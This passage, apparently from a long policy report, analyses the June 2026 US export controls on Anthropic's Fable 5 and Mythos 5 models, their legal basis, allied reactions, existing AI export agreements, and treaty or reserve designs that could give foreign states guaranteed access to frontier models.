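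Critics suspected revenge for the Pentagon dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fed that suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the administration also asked OpenAI in late June to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That was a request, however, and OpenAI had shown the government its model beforehand. The most likely motive lies somewhere between safety and revenge. One official told the Washington Post that the controls would end once Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's protections and accounted for everyone who had received Mythos. The second condition had nothing to do with Amazon's finding, which suggests that officials distrusted the company and that the finding gave them a reason to act on that distrust.

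### What came back, and for whom

The two models returned on different terms.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Users before 12 June | The general public and businesses worldwide | A small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Still nobody | Over 100 American companies and federal agencies, with their foreign employees |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
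| From 1 July | Everyone, worldwide | The approved American organisations; others as Anthropic "coordinates" with the government |

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named organisations and their foreign staff. He explained that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use the model (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, while a bank in Paris could not. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, who could work on the model again.

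Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocks the reported behaviour in over 99 per cent of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about weaknesses, staff for joint research and significant computing power for government testing. The company presents these commitments as building on earlier cooperation, and nobody has published a document making them conditions for lifting the controls. In his announcement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick nevertheless described weeks of work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no American statute required such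 approval.

The end of the legal control did not by itself restore foreign access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to "domestic and international partners" in Glasswing. A short update the next day announced that access to both models was "now restored", without specifying which partners that included. A foreign power company that had used Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities in its own network was no longer legally barred from using it, but still had to wait for Anthropic and Washington to reach an understanding.

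### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Kessler told Congress that the letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

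The letter to Anthropic was based on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

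Remote use of a model is hard to treat as an export because nothing obviously leaves the country. When someone in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only an answer crosses the border. BIS's own past advice also counts against treating this as an export, as it does with the later rule on renting out chips. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. As late as January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

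Commerce could answer that access does give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a good rejoinder. The export rules treat showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But they exempt object code, the version that machines run, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't count as releasing the technology, distillation probably shouldn't either.

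Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might itself count as technology under the rules, which define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This would justify controlling some answers. It could justify blocking all foreign use only if the company's filters failed to separate those answers from the rest, and whether they did was the point in dispute. The letter also named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

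The requirement's breadth is even harder to defend from the text. The regulation on military intelligence concerns listed countries, but Commerce applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk, but they know of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. A defender can reply that a control limited to a few countries would stop very little, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from Portugal. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the case that officials who fear a dangerous transfer should act broadly at first to stop it and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

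Rozenshtein judged the government's authority plausible on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The lawyers who wrote after reading it were more doubtful, and their argument seems stronger on API access. A control on the weights themselves would have a much stronger legal basis, but it would hardly affect customers, who never receive the weights.

No court had settled the matter when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the review that American courts ordinarily give to agency decisions. A challenger therefore has to argue that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it decided badly.

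### How allied governments reacted

Britain asked for an exemption, but the answer was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026), published on 17 June. Britain had an unusually good claim because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release.

The European Commission complained more mildly. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the order further illustrated why Europe needs technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. HotNews.ro's *„Războiul AI a început deja*, citing Euractiv, reports that a Commission official conceded that the models raise serious cybersecurity problems and said that talks with allies were continuing. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni,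 după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that France's minister for European affairs, Benjamin Haddad, wrote that Europe could not afford to remain an open market dependent on technology controlled elsewhere.

Much of the strongest language came from politicians outside government, including several candidates in the 2027 French presidential election. Al Carns, a British member of parliament who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, although it had been released only three days earlier. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, asked for Fable 5 back.

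The leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced democracies, began a summit in France on 15 June, where they could have raised the matter with Trump and Amodei in person. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order there, and the meeting with the AI companies was inconclusive.

The public record of those weeks contains far more statements than decisions. The Commission's package of laws and plans for technological sovereignty, often cited as Europe's answer, was presented a week before the order, according to 24 Chasa's *Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. The Commission was also preparing an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced an industrial project to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model, which did not commit public money. None of these was a budget, contract or law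 that a government adopted because of the suspension. Europeans also disagreed about what to buy. Some researchers wanted a European model, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access by contract, backed by data-centre investment and credible trade threats.

### Pressure on the company, with foreign users in the way

In the dispute over fuel for Tarapur, India had a thirty-year agreement, years of warning and an argument about treaty law that American officials had to answer. Foreign users of Fable 5 had no agreement with the American government and lost the model within hours. Under the letter, Anthropic's only formal remedy was to apply for a licence. Users had no formal remedy, and Britain could only make requests.

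The order treated allies and rivals alike, although American export law often sorts countries into groups with different privileges. Commerce could have exempted a few close partners on the first day. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who found it absurd that a government willing to export advanced chips to China would keep America's best models from Britain. Being an ally gave a country no protection, at least in a case where officials feared misuse by anyone who could open an account.

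Washington did not demand anything from a foreign government in return for access in any reported account of the episode. This differs from the leverage Hirschman described and from Pauly's cases of coercion, in which the target can at least try to satisfy the coercer. Tariff concessions or a vote at the United Nations would not have met the conditions, which concerned Anthropic's safeguards and its list of customers. A guarantee of access for recipients that behave well would not have helped either, since no recipient had misbehaved.

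Anthropic, by contrast, did make concessions to its government. Kessler drew the lesson for its competitors when he told the House committee in July that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the executive order. Congress may yet create a proper legal basis for a power of recall, which Anthropic says it wants. Until then, a foreign customer's access to any American developer's models depends partly on how well that developer gets on with the White House.

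The suspension is a poor guide to how much a long cut-off would hurt. Customers had used Fable 5 for three days and lost it for nineteen, with the previous model still available, so few had given up their alternatives. In the model of a recipient's choice described earlier, the additional harm *D* was close to its minimum. It would be greater for a hospital system that had depended on American models for three years and faced an order covering all of them. Customers did not leave in large numbers, but for the same reason this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a longer cut-off.

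The suspension's short duration partly supports those who expect suppliers to restrain themselves. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. But Americans had lost the models too, and over 100 American companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back before any foreign organisation did. Anthropic cut off American customers only because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, and law firms were soon advising companies to consider checking their users' nationality. Once providers can do that reliably, an order like the one of 12 June would not affect American customers, and they would have much less reason to press for its repeal.

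## What current AI agreements between states promise

The United States has signed several documents on AI with other governments and runs a programme to sell them American technology. But none of the published texts contains an enforceable guarantee of access to frontier models.

| Instrument | What it supplies | For how long | Who can end it | Notice and remedy for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
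| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Permission to buy chips, up to a ceiling | Ceilings for 2025 to 2027 | The Commerce Department, by a new rule or by not enforcing the old one | None |
| American AI Exports Program, from July 2025 | Licensing help, finance and promotion for American sellers | No stated term for buyers | The Commerce Department, on its view of the national interest | None stated |
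| US–UAE data-centre deal, May 2025 | Data centres that American companies run | Not public | The Commerce Department, through chip licences; the operators | Not public |
| UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Cooperation on AI, nuclear power and quantum technology | Open-ended | Either government | None; the text is not legally binding |
| OpenAI's agreements with governments | Data centres, ChatGPT subscriptions, joint projects | Varies | Either party; the American government by an order to OpenAI | Whatever the commercial contract allows |
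| Pax Silica declarations, 2025 and 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains | No stated term | Any signatory, by no longer taking part | None |

### The tiered chip rule and its successors

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to specifying how much computing power each country could buy. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips almost without limit. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Every other country could buy up to 790 million units of total processing performance over the three years to 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could double this limit by signing a security arrangement with the United States, and approved data-centre companies could exceed it.

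A cap on chip imports doesn't oblige anyone to sell, but a ministry in Warsaw could work out from the rule how many chips its companies might import and how to raise that number. Many governments resented their place in the list, which put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier. Some of Trump's supporters agreed. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* criticises the rule for needlessly alienating allies such as Portugal.

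BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. According to the America First Policy Institute, the Commerce Department had a replacement ready by March 2026 that would have considered agreements between governments and how much computing power each customer wanted. The department withdrew that too. A data-centre company in Malaysia that began planning in January 2025 has therefore faced a national ceiling, then hardly any restriction, and since November 2026 a licence requirement, all through changes that the United States could make without Malaysia's consent.

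### An export programme that makes its promises to sellers

The Trump administration preferred to promote exports rather than ration them. In July 2025 an executive order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications. The administration has since replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, so the programme is now the American SI Exports Program. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups, led by 19 companies. It had received 78 applications.

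The chosen groups get priority in export licensing, introductions to federal lenders and help from American officials abroad, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Foreign governments get a catalogue. Selection brings government support but not an export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The American government thus makes its commitments to American sellers, and even they get faster licensing decisions without guaranteed approval.

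The American AI Exports Program favours dependence on American suppliers at every layer. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) lists the main conditions. In principle, at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value must be American, and the models must come from companies under majority American ownership. Chinese open-weight models are excluded. A foreign company such as France's Mistral could supply the model only by special exemption and only in its home country. The Commerce Department has wide discretion to choose the groups of suppliers, and loosely tests whether they serve the national interest. A country that bought a whole package would have more to replace after a cut-off than one that bought only a model.

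A second route into the programme may suit cautious buyers better. From 30 November, the programme was due to accept groups formed for a particular foreign deal, and these groups need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. A government could then ask for a frontier model to run alongside equipment it already had.

GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, expects any American administration to use access to reward and pressure other states as long as American companies keep their lead. It suggests that Washington might offer export-restricted technology only to countries that bought American products at every layer of the AI stack. But it also considers the possibility that the administration has no settled plan for its AI exports programme. In either case, buyers get no commitment to continued supply. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want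 officials to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

### The Gulf data centres

In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run its data centres. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. IFP, a Washington think tank, writes that the American government had spent a year in intensive talks with the UAE before the announcement, and that it could not do the same with dozens of countries at once.

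After the announcement, the Commerce Department still had to license the chips. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. The governments have published summaries of the campus deal but not its full terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers notice or compensation.

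The guarantees mentioned in the public statements come from the buyer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the deal's "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion", meaning assurances that the chips would not end up in China. The America First Policy Institute means the same thing when it asks for more "security guarantees" in American exports.

Military attacks, as well as political decisions, can cut off access. Early in 2026 Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the UAE, and banks and payment services suffered severe outages. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), Amazon normally shifts work to other countries in such an emergency, but the UAE's rules on keeping data in the country limited this. The rules were meant to protect the UAE from foreign control, but they also made it more vulnerable to attack.

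### Britain's deal and OpenAI's agreements

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The deal is a memorandum of understanding that creates no legal obligations, and its start depends on progress on a wider trade deal. Three months later the United States suspended it, reportedly out of frustration with Britain's digital services tax and food standards, neither of which concerned AI.

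The deal provides for joint research, AI exports and cooperation between the two governments' AI testing bodies. It doesn't promise Britain access to any model, so it could not have helped when Britain asked for an exemption from the June 2026 order. Britain has since signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries, but the declaration does not mention the earlier deal.

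OpenAI makes agreements directly with governments. Its "OpenAI for Countries" programme, launched in May 2025, offers to help countries build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in coordination with the American government. That July, Britain signed a legally non-binding memorandum with the company to explore investment in data centres and the use of OpenAI's models in public services.

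Most of the commercial contracts behind such announcements are unpublished. Some may specify service levels and penalties that a court could enforce against OpenAI, but contracts of this kind usually excuse a supplier that stops service to obey the law.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The State Department launched Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains, in December 2025. News reports give different numbers of members because they count signatories of different documents. Ten countries joined the initiative's founding declaration in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed on behalf of the EU. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) then listed 21 members, counting the EU as one. It also reported that 35 countries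 had signed a separate declaration on "AI opportunity", which commits them to favour growth over strict regulation.

The State Department's text of the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 lists ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews, which cites the Financial Times. No report has confirmed that they did.

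The declaration's signatories agree that their economic security depends on protecting critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and data networks, and sensitive technology whose theft or misuse could endanger them. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), uses the word "access" twice. The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", and a later clause calls for protection from "undue access, influence, or control". A footnote accommodates signatories who prefer the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". The declaration has no provision on supply, duration, withdrawal or disputes.

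A recipient could still quote some of the accord's language back to the United States. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and coordinate against economic coercion. At the launch, the State Department described the aim as reducing "coercive dependencies", which VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) explains as reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure. Reliance on American frontier models fits that description, although the signatories were presumably thinking of Chinese minerals. This argument might embarrass American officials, but no court or panel could rule on it.

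The declaration didn't protect its signatories from new export controls. BIS released its rule on foreign data centres the day they signed it (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The rule's licence requirement covers Singapore, one of the ten signatories.

More may come from the five working groups the signatories have proposed. One would deal with AI adoption and another with security and resilience, and officials at the signing discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The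 fund would pay for minerals, factories and infrastructure, not for the use of models.

### Who decides on the strongest models

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, control access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Since July 2026, partners in both have reportedly needed the American government's approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays this from CNBC, whose account rests on two unnamed sources. The government decides through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.

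The White House had already approved a list of organisations for Anthropic's earlier Mythos model that spring, so the change was less abrupt than it sounds. But a foreign hospital or power company that wants Mythos 5 now needs approval from both Anthropic and the American government, and none of the agreements described above entitles it to either.

Access also goes to organisations rather than states. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that Anthropic had said it would extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, an average of fewer than ten per country. If a country's largest bank gets access, the government has still obtained nothing for the other banks. The Commerce Department also kept its power to withdraw access when it lifted the June controls.

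The European Commission has tried to negotiate access. On 1 July 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos through Glasswing. The EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber at the time. A European delegation was also in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier added that European legislation was not up for negotiation, which suggests that officials expected Washington to ask for changes, though Axios reports no such demand.

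The talks had not resolved the Commission's complaint by December. At a technology summit in Paris, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. She wanted Europe to concentrate its investment where its dependence was most dangerous.

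Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios in July that trusted partners should help design controls so that all of them could apply similar standards, instead of having controls imposed on them. He attended the San Francisco meeting in November, but the declaration signed there gives partners no role in American decisions about models.

### The American case for loose terms

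American analysts want access to stay revocable for practical reasons. IFP advised the Commerce Department to favour cloud services run by American companies, especially in countries that are not close allies. The operator can then check who its customers are, keep records of how they use the chips and "revoke access if necessary", control that a company loses when it ships chips abroad.

The worry about diversion has some basis. The America First Policy Institute cites a data centre in Malaysia where the Chinese company ByteDance has used 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, apparently without breaking any law. The institute wants software that reports the location of exported chips to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and checks on the kind of work foreign data centres do. It would also require companies selling to high-risk countries to go through the export programme,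 so that buyers there couldn't get American chips without American models and operators.

Companies also have a commercial interest in other countries' dependence. IFP sees an advantage in cloud subscriptions because they tie a company's success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". However, it also warns that most countries want American technology "but not American dependency", and that many may see long-term partnerships as coercive.

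The risk that customers will resell computing power to Chinese companies justifies less discretion to withdraw access than the United States now keeps. A contract could let the supplier cut off a customer caught doing this and still promise every other customer a fixed term and a notice period. A better argument for open-ended discretion is that nobody can list every dangerous thing a future model will be able to do.

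IFP proposes that the Commerce Department set basic security requirements for every package that gives a foreign country large amounts of computing power, partly to spare companies unexpected costs when export controls change. Recipients would also benefit, because strict conditions they know before buying are easier to plan around than lenient ones that BIS may tighten later.

### Proposals for firmer assurances

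Some American policy institutes think the United States will lose customers unless it offers more. Eleven days before the June order, Scott and Pan (2026) warned in *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, that fear of an American "kill switch" was pushing Europe and others towards digital sovereignty. They want Washington to agree contingency plans with its allies and give "better assurances" that their infrastructure and services will keep running through geopolitical crises. They do not say what legal form the assurances should take or what would happen if Washington broke them.

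The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) proposes concentrating the export programme on treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South, with diplomats addressing their concerns about sovereignty. An ally would then know that it has priority as a customer, but not that supply would continue in an emergency.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues that verbal assurances won't be enough and the programme should support technical protection. Its main proposal is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted while it is being processed, so that even the cloud provider can't read it. This would weaken Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect but not their chokepoint effect, since the operator can stop an encrypted service as quickly as any other.

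CNAS also wants the programme to offer American open-weight models, after checks for dangerous capabilities, to countries that would accept weaker performance in return for local control. Of these proposals, only this one would leave the recipient with a working model after a cut-off. But CNAS would keep the frontier models closed and offer them to trusted markets, so access to them could still be withdrawn.

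## Treaties and shared institutions that would bind the supplier

A supplier state that wanted to give firmer assurances could sign a treaty, join a club that trades access for compliance, deposit models and chips with a third party, or share ownership of the developer. These designs differ most in what a recipient would still have if the supplier broke its commitments. A treaty would leave the recipient with a legal claim, while the most ambitious published proposal would leave it with data centres and possibly a working model.

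### What a treaty could promise

An access treaty would probably need five clauses. The table tests each of them against the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

| Clause | What the supplier state promises | Likely effect in June 2026 | How the supplier could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Foreign customers get the same models, prices and speed as domestic ones | Foreign partners could have claimed Mythos 5 on 26 June, when American ones got it back | Keep the best models inside a government programme with no ordinary customers |
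| Notice | No suspension without, say, 90 days' warning | Users would have kept Fable 5, since the dispute ended in 19 days | Invoke an emergency exception |
| Closed list of grounds | Suspension only for reasons the treaty names | The Commerce Department would have had to give a reason | Stretch a listed reason, most likely safety |
| Arbitration | Outside arbitrators settle disputes | Little, because the models returned so soon | Delay, or ignore the ruling |
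| Compensation | A fixed payment if access stops | Some money for the lost days | Refuse to pay |

A parity clause, which would bar the supplier from cutting off foreign customers unless it also cut off domestic ones, would be only a small burden in normal times and might do the most good. When Americans lost the models along with foreigners in June, they had their own reasons to want them back, and under a parity clause the same would be true of any cutoff. The clause would also cover slowed or restricted access if an auditor could compare waiting times and usage limits for foreign and domestic customers. But it would not help if the supplier were willing to withdraw a model from everyone. It would also need a rule about which domestic customers count, because a foreign bank would have no comparable domestic customer if only the security agencies had a model.

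A notice period is harder to obtain. No supplier would agree to keep a model running for 90 days after learning that it helps people build weapons, so the treaty would have to allow immediate suspension on some safety grounds. The treaty's value depends on how narrowly the parties define those grounds and who applies them. The parties could limit the damage by agreeing that a suspension never extends to the previous model. Anthropic's customers kept the previous model in June only because the order didn't cover it.

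Compensation changes the recipient's decision in a way that the earlier model can measure. Access is worth *V*, the recipient's alternative is worth *A*, and a cut-off does additional harm *D*. If the recipient also receives a payment *C* when access stops, the highest risk of a cut-off it should tolerate becomes

(*V* − *A*) / (*V* + *D* − *C*).

With *V* at 10, *A* at 4 and *D* at 20, the tolerable risk is 0.20 without compensation and 0.40 with a payment of 15. The payment also deters the supplier. In the earlier example, the supplier gained 12 and lost 10 from a cut-off. The payment raises its loss to 25, which exceeds the gain, so its threat to cut off access is no longer credible.

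All this assumes that the supplier pays. A recipient that thinks it has only an even chance of collecting should count the payment as 7.5, which lowers the tolerable risk to about 0.27. The money therefore needs to be in a third country before any dispute begins. The payment shouldn't exceed *V* + *D*, or 30 here, because the recipient would profit from provoking a cut-off if it were larger.

### Why a later American government could override the treaty

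India's experience with fuel for Tarapur showed that Congress can forbid what an earlier agreement promised. The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), in which New York merchants sued to recover import duties that they believed a treaty barred. The Court held that treaties and statutes have equal legal force, so the later one prevails if they conflict, provided that the treaty term is "self-executing", meaning that courts can apply it without further legislation. A foreign government that objects to the result has to take its complaint to the American government. Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land* quotes another opinion, in which the Court said that enforcing a treaty depends on "the interest and the honor" of the governments that made it.

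American judges don't look for such conflicts, but when one is unavoidable they let the later statute win, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. *The Dubious Constitutional Origins of Treaty Overrides* (2022), a law article, notes that the Supreme Court has narrowed this rule to cases where Congress has clearly expressed its intention to override. It also says that overrides violate the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose relevant articles the United States accepts as binding custom. The United States has still overridden treaties routinely. Negotiators could use the requirement of clear intent by having Congress declare, when it implements the treaty, that no later law affects access unless it names the treaty. A later Congress could still override the treaty by naming it, but couldn't do so by accident or in vague language.

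The president already has emergency powers that could be used to restrict access. The June order relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a 1977 law lets the president block many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would be later than both laws, so under the Court's rule a self-executing promise of access could, in principle, limit the powers Congress granted in them.

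A recipient shouldn't rely on this argument. The government would argue that the promise was not self-executing, or that a security exception covered its order. The 2018 act's exemption from the usual court review might also keep a foreign customer from getting a judge to compare the two texts. The argument also requires a treaty rather than an executive agreement. Mulligan (2018), in *International Law and Agreements*, explains that a treaty binds the United States only with the Senate's consent, while an executive agreement doesn't need it. That consent takes two thirds of the senators voting. A president in a hurry would probably sign an executive agreement, which gives a recipient a much weaker case against a statute.

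*The Dynamic Last-in-Time Rule*, another law article, argues that when the American government submits a treaty dispute to an international tribunal, courts should treat the submission as the latest legal act. A court could then give effect to the tribunal's decision despite a contradictory statute. It would be hard to persuade a court of this after *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a judgment of the International Court of Justice as binding in American courts without legislation.

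So an American government could break an access treaty without breaking domestic law. It would damage its reputation and lose whatever the recipient withheld in return. The recipient would also have a good legal argument and would keep any money the United States had already deposited abroad.

### Clubs that trade access for compliance

A supplier has more reason to keep a promise to a club of states than to a single recipient, because breaking it would offend every member. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes such a club, built around the United States and its democratic allies and loosely inspired by the nuclear treaties. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. They would share its benefits, especially with poorer states that would otherwise gain little. They would also coordinate export controls so that outsiders couldn't undercut the arrangement.

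Recipients would help write the offer. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, cash, and "dedicated inference capacity", which presumably means chips set aside to run models for one country. Reserved chips would protect a country against throttling as long as their owner kept its commitment.

O'Keefe gives more attention to recipients that break their commitments than to suppliers that do. He warns that a state might leave the club and keep the chips and weights it had received, so he wants benefits that are "robust to their defection". Noncompliant states would risk expulsion and lose access to frontier hardware and software. He suggests that states may want to formalise how they coordinate export controls, with procedures to check a dominant member's unilateral impulses, but he doesn't design the procedures. These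 two aims conflict, because anything that stops a recipient from keeping a model after it leaves the club also leaves it without one when the supplier withdraws. If the United States defected, the other members would keep little beyond their cash and trained engineers.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a narrower club, the Secure Chips Agreement. An international AI agency would set safety standards and inspect compliance. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could be reassessed. Belfield expects the threat to work because chips go out of date within months or years, so nobody can stockpile enough of them.

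For a recipient, published standards and outside inspectors would be better than a rule the Commerce Department can rewrite alone. But the agreement would restrict exports to noncompliant states without obliging anyone to sell to compliant ones. Even if Indonesia passed every inspection, Washington could still refuse a licence. Indonesia's best hope would be the other states in the supply chain, since Belfield notes that many steps in making the chips depend on a single company, for instance in the Netherlands or Taiwan. He does not propose a penalty for a chip-producing state that excludes a compliant customer.

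His more ambitious design is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies pay for frontier models together. Members would get access over the internet, or the project would send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which could adapt the model and serve local users. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and notify or consult the others. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by its security services.

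He proposes that allies respond to American misconduct with "voice" and "exit", terms he takes from Hirschman. They could object and, if that failed, withdraw their money, researchers and chipmaking equipment. He mentions a rival project without the United States as a possible threat, but calls it a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. Exit would also become less effective over time, because leaving before the training run can delay the model, but after the run an ally has already helped to pay for a model located in another country.

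Sending out the weights would change this, because the licensed bodies would still have a working model. Belfield suggests doing so for efficiency and speed of response, with monitors to prevent copying. His preferred comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners get technology and places in the queue according to what they pay. That precedent is not encouraging, because the United States expelled Turkey from it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey was a partner and made parts for the aircraft.

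### A reserve of computing power

An institution with its own chips and models could keep serving a recipient whose usual supplier had stopped. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a body of roughly this kind, the Frontier AI Collaborative, and lists the IAEA's fuel bank among the institutions it could be based on. Governments and companies would pool money to buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it, mainly to societies that the market serves badly. Membership could also reward states for accepting safety rules, and a neutral coalition with strong technology might make it less dangerous for any state to fall behind in an AI race.

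Ho and colleagues doubt this would work. Poor countries often lack the infrastructure and training to use AI, and a body that spreads powerful general-purpose models may spread dangerous ones. They would restrict the movement of model weights and perhaps exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. They don't discuss what happens if the state that hosts the machines or the developers turns against the Collaborative. The outcome would depend on what the Collaborative owned. If it had only bought access from American companies, an American order would stop its service along with everyone else's.

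A reserve meant to survive such an order would need stricter rules. The following design is an illustration.

- **Host.** An international body owns the chips and divides them between two countries, neither of them the supplier state, so that no single host can close the reserve. Singapore would be an awkward choice, because the American licence rule of November 2026 covers it. Wherever the sites are, the supplier state must waive in advance any right to attach new conditions to the chips.
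- **Models.** The reserve always has the best open-weight models installed. American developers also deposit encrypted copies of their general models. Members may run these with the usual safety filters, but may not retrain them or take copies. The models with the strongest hacking abilities stay out.
- **Release.** A case-by-case decision like the uranium bank's would be too slow for a hospital. Here, automatic tests check whether a member's accounts still work. After 24 hours without service, any three of five keyholders can unlock the deposited model. The supplier state holds at most one key.
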